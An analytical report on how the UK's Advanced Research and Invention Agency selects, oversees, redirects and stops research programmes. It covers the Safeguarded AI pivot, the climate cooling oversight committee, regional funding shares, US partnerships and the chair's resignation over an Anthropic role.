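Gur described the application as three pages on why the applicant is obsessed with the idea and why nobody else will fund it, and said applicants get an answer within three weeks. Winners can change their approach during the project. ARIA expects many seeds to show that an idea won't work, and considers that an excellent result if the idea and the method were good. A successful seed can grow into a larger project or inspire a programme.

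Some early winners asked to do the work outside their university laboratories, so ARIA began asking applicants where they would like to work. In the next call about 23 per cent answered "Still Undecided". Gur thought ARIA might be the only government funder in the world to offer that option.

### Choosing the teams

Once ARIA approves a programme, it normally invites proposals through an open competition, although it can make a direct award in some circumstances. Universities, companies, charities and individuals can apply. Most applicants have to do more than half of the work in Britain. While a call for proposals is open, directors are not allowed to meet applicants one to one, which keeps the competition fair but stops the kind of conversations that shaped the programme.

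ARIA first screens the proposals for conflicts of interest and risks to national security. Outside experts then review them under confidentiality agreements to "generate additional data points" for the final decision (ARIA, 2024). The Programme Director leads the selection. ARIA may also use an AI system as an extra reviewer, but a staff member must read every proposal it assesses, and a human makes the final decision.

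Gur told the committee that directors do not choose projects by vote. Outside reviewers sometimes ask how ARIA could turn down the best-known person in the field, and the director answers that a postdoctoral researcher's idea is closer to what the programme needs. Gur also likes proposals that divide experts. He thought ARIA should look hardest at ideas that a minority strongly believes in, because another funder will probably support an idea everyone likes, and an idea nobody likes is probably bad. This is a sensible way to find unusual projects, but it relies on the director to tell a neglected idea from a bad one with a few enthusiastic supporters. Rejected applicants cannot easily challenge that judgement, because ARIA gives them no feedback.

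ARIA pays successful teams, which it calls Creators, 100 per cent of their eligible costs. Creators normally own any resulting inventions. ARIA takes no shares, and it limits the stake a university can take when its researchers start a company from the work. It charges a small royalty when someone transfers or licenses the intellectual property to a foreign organisation. This is much milder than the ten-year control over such transfers that peers wanted in 2021.

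For Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple ran separate competitions for different parts of the programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams won funding in April 2025 to apply the method to real problems, and that Oxford researchers led two of the projects. The start-up HASH led a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, for which it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

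That spring ARIA was also offering £14.2 million for software tools, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue. The largest award was to be £18 million for one non-profit organisation to train the AI systems. ARIA set aside a further £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for that award.

### Reviewing, stopping and redirecting

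Each funded team agrees milestones with ARIA and reports on them every quarter. ARIA estimates that the paperwork takes two to four hours, followed by an hour's meeting with the director's team. The team then rates the project green for exceptional progress, amber for credible progress with known uncertainties, or red if the project may fail unless something substantial changes. ARIA tells Creators to expect amber for much of a project and not to take it as a criticism.

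After a review, the director can change a project's budget or goals in consultation with the team. ARIA can end a project if it misses its milestones and has no other way to contribute to the programme, or if a key person leaves and there is no acceptable replacement. If ARIA has agreed to support a PhD student for their whole degree, it keeps paying even if it ends the project early.

Bramhavar used these powers within six months, when he decided that two of the projects he had funded in Scaling Compute were not what he had expected. ARIA moved to shut them down after talking to the teams. Gur told the committee that the agency celebrated when directors marked a project red, because it meant they were learning. Two closures are weak evidence of a habit, but they show a director admitting mistakes in his own choices without being forced to.

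Dalrymple went further and stopped part of his own programme. By autumn 2025 he doubted that the £18 million for training AI systems was worth spending. The last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, had found the same. He now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the skills the programme needed without ARIA's help.

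In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel a competition so close to its deadline. He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably choose no winner. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Gur did too in a call soon afterwards. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools.

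Given Dalrymple's forecast, this was the right decision, and few public funders could have made it so quickly. But the speed hurt applicants, who had been preparing bids when ARIA withdrew the money just before the deadline. ARIA later also dropped a second round of funding for practical applications, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

Ammann took over as Programme Director in early 2026 from Dalrymple, who had led the programme for almost three years and stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. ARIA presented the handover as proof that its programmes can outlive their founders, and contrasted itself with organisations that assume progress depends on continuity. But this handover had a great deal of continuity, and a newcomer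 taking over a half-finished programme would be a much harder test.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which gave up one of Dalrymple's main aims, to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. She judged that international agreement was now unlikely to come in time. The programme would instead help society withstand AI's dangers, starting with cyberattacks. When a director can rewrite the goal halfway through, it is hard to say whether a programme has adapted or failed. Safeguarded AI did some of both, since it kept its tools but dropped its plan for governing AI.

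The new work uses formal verification, which proves mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Fisher had led a DARPA programme, HACMS, that showed this could work. Its verified software held up against sustained attacks by friendly hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But large systems took far too much human effort to verify, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

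ARIA offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing, and planned for them to work in eight-week sprints so they could keep raising their ambitions as AI improved. By the end of October 2026 it had chosen eight projects worth £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones and other devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

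## How free are Programme Directors in practice, and who checks them?

A Programme Director chooses the research, but the chief executive has to approve it. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 that a director had run a review for every major funding decision and that he had then approved the result. ARIA had 16 directors at the time, which he said was few enough that he or one of them could explain any project the agency funded. Most others who oversee ARIA can question a director's choices but can't block them.

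| Who | Power over research |
|---|---|
| Programme Director | Designs the programme, selects the teams, redirects projects |
| Chief executive | Approves or refuses each programme and each major funding decision |
| Board | Agrees the annual plan and how much risk to take; stays out of projects |
| Board's ethics committee | Reviews programmes and makes recommendations; cannot stop them |
| Ministers | Appoint the chair; can intervene in research only on national security grounds |
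| National Audit Office | Audits the accounts |

In November 2024 Gur told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that a programme had to pass four tests: it needed a reasonable chance of transforming something important if it succeeded, a difference from what other funders were doing, a clear aim, and a responsible approach to regulation and ethics. Baroness Willis, a plant scientist, asked who "kicks the tyres", pointing out that the Gates Foundation had already paid for extensive work on C4 rice, an attempt to give the crop a more efficient form of photosynthesis. Gur replied that Burnett had gone through several versions of her plants programme before settling on a much stranger target, a synthetic organelle (a working compartment inside a cell) that plants could maintain and transfer within a species. Outside researchers could comment on her thesis, but ARIA staff judged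 it.

It is hard to tell how often the executive team refuses a programme. Clifford had worried that eight directors might produce only four programmes, but the first cohort produced one each. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports that the agency aimed to launch seven new programmes the following year and launched eight. Directors may well have dropped or improved weak ideas before asking for approval. But the launch target also gives the executive team some reason to approve a programme that is merely good.

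ARIA seems to share the worry. Its list of top strategic risks for 2025–26 includes two new entries, "Programme selection and challenge" and "Portfolio management too passive". It responded to the first by tightening its minimum standards for approval and hiring Rowstron as chief technology officer to test proposals. By March 2026 Rowstron had moved to a job promoting the use of AI in research, and ARIA was recruiting a chief science and technology officer. ARIA responded to the second risk by introducing an annual review of every programme.

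### Why ARIA will not let a committee decide

Gur objected to committees. He told MPs that a committee with the power to stop research would have to be conservative and would "go to the lowest common denominator". Deciding by consensus narrows the range of research bets, which ARIA needs to keep wide.

The board therefore debates how much risk the agency should take and leaves the choice of projects alone. It wants a lot of scientific risk and, Clifford said, no financial risk. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, had reason to doubt that this would last. She had helped set up the Technology Strategy Board, now Innovate UK. Its founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in a willingness to take risks, but it faded. Clifford, a former member of Innovate UK's board, answered that Innovate UK's board does not govern it as ARIA's board governs ARIA, and that Innovate UK has no legal mandate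 of its own to take risks.

The board's ethics committee met twice in 2025–26, although it should review ethical risks three times a year under ARIA's framework. A separate group of ethics advisers does more of the daily work. They advise directors, train staff and have helped select projects in several programmes.

### The climate cooling programme

Exploring Climate Cooling has tested these arrangements harder than any other programme. Mark Symes, the electrochemist in the first cohort, runs the programme, which funds research on whether people could deliberately cool the planet, for instance by making clouds reflect more sunlight. Such work is controversial because an intervention in one place could affect the weather elsewhere, and nobody has settled who would have the right to decide whether to intervene.

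Symes changed the programme in response to early comments. He added rules on what applicants could propose, and he and ARIA set up an oversight committee of international experts. The committee reviewed every proposal ARIA intended to fund and made recommendations to Gur, who made the decision. It can ask for any information about the projects and can voice concerns in public at any time without asking permission.

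Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked Gur whether the committee could say "Stop". He replied that it could not, and that this was very important. Gardner said people who work on AI ethics often want a formal point at which someone decides whether a project goes ahead. She found his explanation understandable but clearly had more to say about it.

Gur's argument is much stronger against letting committees choose research than against letting one stop it. A panel that could halt an experiment only on safety grounds would not be ranking proposals or looking for consensus. It might still make directors timid, since a director with three years in the job would hesitate to spend one of them on work that a panel could cancel. For most of ARIA's programmes, that risk is a good enough reason not to have such a panel. It is a less convincing reason for outdoor climate experiments, where ARIA's own policy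 is to take no significant risks with the environment. The committee's right to speak out is a real check, because a public warning from experts ARIA had chosen would be very hard to ignore, but the decision would still rest with the agency that wanted to do the research.

When members of the public objected, ARIA published answers to their questions, along with the proposals and contracts. Gur said that some of the concerns were real, but that many critics did not seem to have read about what ARIA was doing. He said nothing in the programme would release toxic chemicals into the environment. Even Gardner told the hearing that a geoengineering project "had to be brought down". ARIA later corrected this, saying that it had closed none of the projects and that the programme was continuing. In 2025–26 the agency spent £8.7 million in that field.

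Publishing the contracts is a good way to answer people who have been misinformed, but it does not address the objections of those who understand the research and oppose it, such as the ETC Group, a campaign organisation that has for years wanted a ban on geoengineering, including outdoor experiments. ARIA chose to publish the contracts. Because freedom of information law does not cover ARIA, the public would have had little power to insist.

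Clifford said the episode had been "quite unpleasant" for staff, but he was glad it had come early. The Secretary of State had defended ARIA's independence, which Clifford considered a crucial test of the agency's mandate. The episode was a fair test of whether ministers would leave a director alone under pressure. There has not yet been a disagreement between the oversight committee and the chief executive to show how one would be handled.

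### Is three to five years long enough?

Gardner, who has worked in research, was more sceptical about the length of programmes. She said that a team with a difficult project may have only just got the apparatus working after three years, and then it has to look for money again. Gur agreed that this was a tension. Programmes last three to five years by default because, he said, parts of a thesis will probably be out of date by then. He expected the most important fields to need a second programme and perhaps a third.

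Clifford was stricter, saying that ARIA should not be the only funder of anything and that if nobody else wants to take over the work after three or five years, "then that is a failure". He had learned as an investor that people naturally expect whoever backs something first to back it again. Gardner replied that this did not sound very different from the short-term funding she and her colleagues had "all suffered from".

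ARIA has since behaved more as Gur described. In February 2026 it announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can test new AI hardware, which follows on from Bramhavar's Scaling Compute programme. Carolan, the quantum physicist who turned to neuroscience, is leading a second neurotechnology programme. Such follow-on work helps researchers in fields that ARIA decides to continue. Gardner's complaint still applies to everyone else, and some good work will probably stop because no one else will fund it. That is tolerable while ARIA remains a small part of a system in which UKRI pays for longer research. As Clifford said, only a narrow slice of what Britain should fund suits ARIA.

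### Can directors join the organisations they fund?

While in post, directors may not fund anything in which they could appear to have a financial interest. But in September 2025 nothing prevented a director from leaving for an organisation to which they had just given £10 million. When Malthouse asked about this, Gur said that ARIA was writing a policy and planned to take it to the board about four weeks later, though he could not promise that the board would approve it. He did not expect the first directors to leave for at least 18 months.

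Dalrymple handed over his programme within about six months but stayed on as an adviser. The 2025–26 annual report explains how board members must declare their interests but mentions no rule for when Programme Directors leave. ARIA may have adopted one without mentioning it there.

Under the rule Gur outlined, a director who starts talking to an organisation about a job would have to tell ARIA at once and withdraw from decisions about that organisation. This would catch the obvious cases but miss a director who favoured a company in the first year and asked it for a job in the third. A ban on joining any funded organisation for a year or two would be stronger, but it would put off the people ARIA wants, who will need jobs when their terms end. A shorter ban, limited to organisations that received large awards from that director, seems a reasonable compromise. ARIA should publish whichever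 rule it adopts.

### Where the money goes

Steve Race, the MP for Exeter, told the same hearing that more than half of ARIA's funding went to London and the south-east. The West Midlands had received 0.8 per cent. Gur answered that directors judge a proposal by how well it fits the programme, which should help people at less famous institutions. When Burnett presented the opportunity seeds on plants she had chosen, he noticed that possibly none was in the south-east of England.

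The annual report gives a different picture, though it covers the awards of a single year:

| Region | Share of research funding awarded, 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| London | 31.5% |
| East of England | 27.6% |
| North West | 8.9% |
| South East | 8.5% |
| Yorkshire and the Humber | 3.1% |
| South West | 2.2% |
| Scotland | 1.9% |
| West Midlands | 1.0% |
| North East | 0.7% |
| Outside the UK | 14.6% |

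London, the South East and the East of England, which includes Cambridge, together received 67.6 per cent of ARIA's total funding and nearly four-fifths of what it awarded within Britain. The share for London and the South East alone is 40 per cent, which looks like an improvement only if the East of England is left out. Wales, Northern Ireland and the East Midlands do not appear in the figures.

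ARIA has responded by looking harder for people before a competition opens, but it does not interfere with the director's choice of winners. Two directors planned trips to eight or nine regions while designing their programmes. ARIA also sets a geographical target for the people directors consult at that stage, but only three of the eight new programmes met it in 2025–26. The agency called the shortfalls marginal. In September 2026 Fisher admitted to peers that "we are not where we want to be".

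A regional quota would change a Programme Director's job far more than any of this, because the director would sometimes have to turn down the team that best suited the programme. ARIA is right to avoid one, but its policy of searching more widely has to change who gets the money eventually, and so far it has not.

### American partners

ARIA's first group of Activation Partners, which help turn its research into products, has nine members. The agency spent £17.7 million on partners in 2025–26, about a seventh of its research budget. One of them, Amodo Design, builds equipment for more than 55 research teams. Another, Fifty Years, trains scientists to start companies. Google DeepMind takes part without payment.

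Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked Fisher on 8 September 2026 why most of ARIA's investment partners were based in the United States. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), he feared that they would become "acquisition partners", passing ARIA's best inventions to foreign investors. He argued that Britain easily attracted investment for discoveries but struggled to turn them into businesses that stayed.

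Fisher said the partners had to set up in Britain and spend all the money there. She thought it mattered more that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investment came from. She said of Drayson's fear, "I don't see that as a huge risk," and added that keeping companies in Britain was a job for the country's whole research and investment system.

Fisher and Drayson were partly talking about different things. ARIA's conditions control where partners spend its money, and partners cannot put it into their own investment funds because ARIA pays only for activities such as fellowships and training. But the conditions don't control who buys a successful company five years later. ARIA takes no shares, and its small royalty on patents that go abroad would hardly deter a large American buyer. Fisher's argument about keeping companies alive is the stronger one, since a failed company brings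 Britain nothing. Still, the risk Drayson raised is real, and ARIA has given up most of the tools that could reduce it.

The share of research money that goes directly abroad is smaller. Narayan (2026), a minister, told Parliament in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* that more than 80 per cent of ARIA's funding goes to teams based in the UK, which agrees with the annual report. By September 2025, Gur said, seven foreign organisations had set up British subsidiaries to take part in ARIA's work, including Motif, an American neurotechnology company that wanted to work with a British circuit maker.

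### The chairman and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 Clifford accepted a senior post at Anthropic, the American AI company, and planned to keep chairing ARIA. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) described the job as managing international affairs. Onwurah called it a "global lobbying role". She wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign two days later.

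McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and decided in August that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. By then, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsored ARIA. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September, and the arrangement ended four days later.

Clifford agreed to remain until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. The government does not appear to have named a new chair by early December. Onwurah had asked when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by leaving the room. McDonald did not answer directly, but asked his officials to look at strengthening the department's rules.

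This was a failure by the people who oversee the board, and it is weak evidence about Programme Directors. The chair does not choose projects or see proposals, so Clifford had no ordinary way of steering a grant to his new employer. But he saw the agency's plans and had a say in its strategy and in who ran it, which was reason enough to object. Fisher told peers that ARIA had played no part in the decision to let him stay. The case does bear on the unfinished exit rule, because ARIA and its department both relied on people withdrawing from particular decisions, and in Clifford's case that was not enough to keep public confidence.

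### What ARIA has to show for the money

Critics at first complained that ARIA spent too little, with only £16.5 million going to research in 2024–25, its second full year. Gur said he had expected this, because ARIA commits money to a programme at the start and pays it out over several years. Clifford also blamed long notice periods in British employment contracts. The agency could not legally start until it had a finance chief, and the one it wanted could not leave her job quickly. Research spending rose to £128.5 million in 2025–26, which supports Gur's explanation.

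The Comptroller and Auditor General approved the accounts for that year without comment. His certificate means that the figures are fair and that ARIA spent the money on purposes Parliament intended. ARIA's internal auditors, Forvis Mazars, gave their highest rating to the way it monitors its programmes. Neither audit assessed the quality of the research.

ARIA reports plenty of numbers, but most of them count what it has done:

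| Figure in the 2025–26 annual report | What it measures |
|---|---|
| £514 million in active research agreements | Activity |
| More than 200 funded teams | Activity |
| Over 5,000 people at Venture Café's events | Activity |
| 26 new companies from Fifty Years' training, with over £7.5 million raised | Early outcome |
| All the first fellows at Cambridge NeuroWorks at the stage of human studies | Early outcome |
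| A battery for Arctic sensors designed and built in three months | Early outcome |

The early outcomes are encouraging, but they are small and hard to interpret. The 26 companies have raised an average of about £290,000 each, which might pay a few people for a year. Some of the founders would surely have started companies anyway, and ARIA does not compare them with similar scientists without such help. The claim that the battery could have taken up to four years under traditional funding is ARIA's own estimate.

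ARIA says it will measure its success by the lives, industries and communities its work transforms. It has no results by that standard yet, which is unsurprising after three years. Gur's own example of such a delay was the mRNA vaccine, which DARPA supported about a decade before the pandemic made it valuable. He proposed watching for earlier signs, such as new technical capabilities, researchers moving into a field and investors following them. These signs are sensible, but a fashionable field can attract people and money without producing anything useful.

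Even a precise target may not make a programme easy to judge. Scaling Compute aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of 1,000. When peers asked what ARIA would do if a project managed only a hundredfold improvement, Gur said it would probably stop or redirect the work. Clifford added that reaching the full target would take far more capital than ARIA has. He said the agency would recognise a clear dead end, but while it was still funding the research it probably would not learn whether the improvement was tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold.
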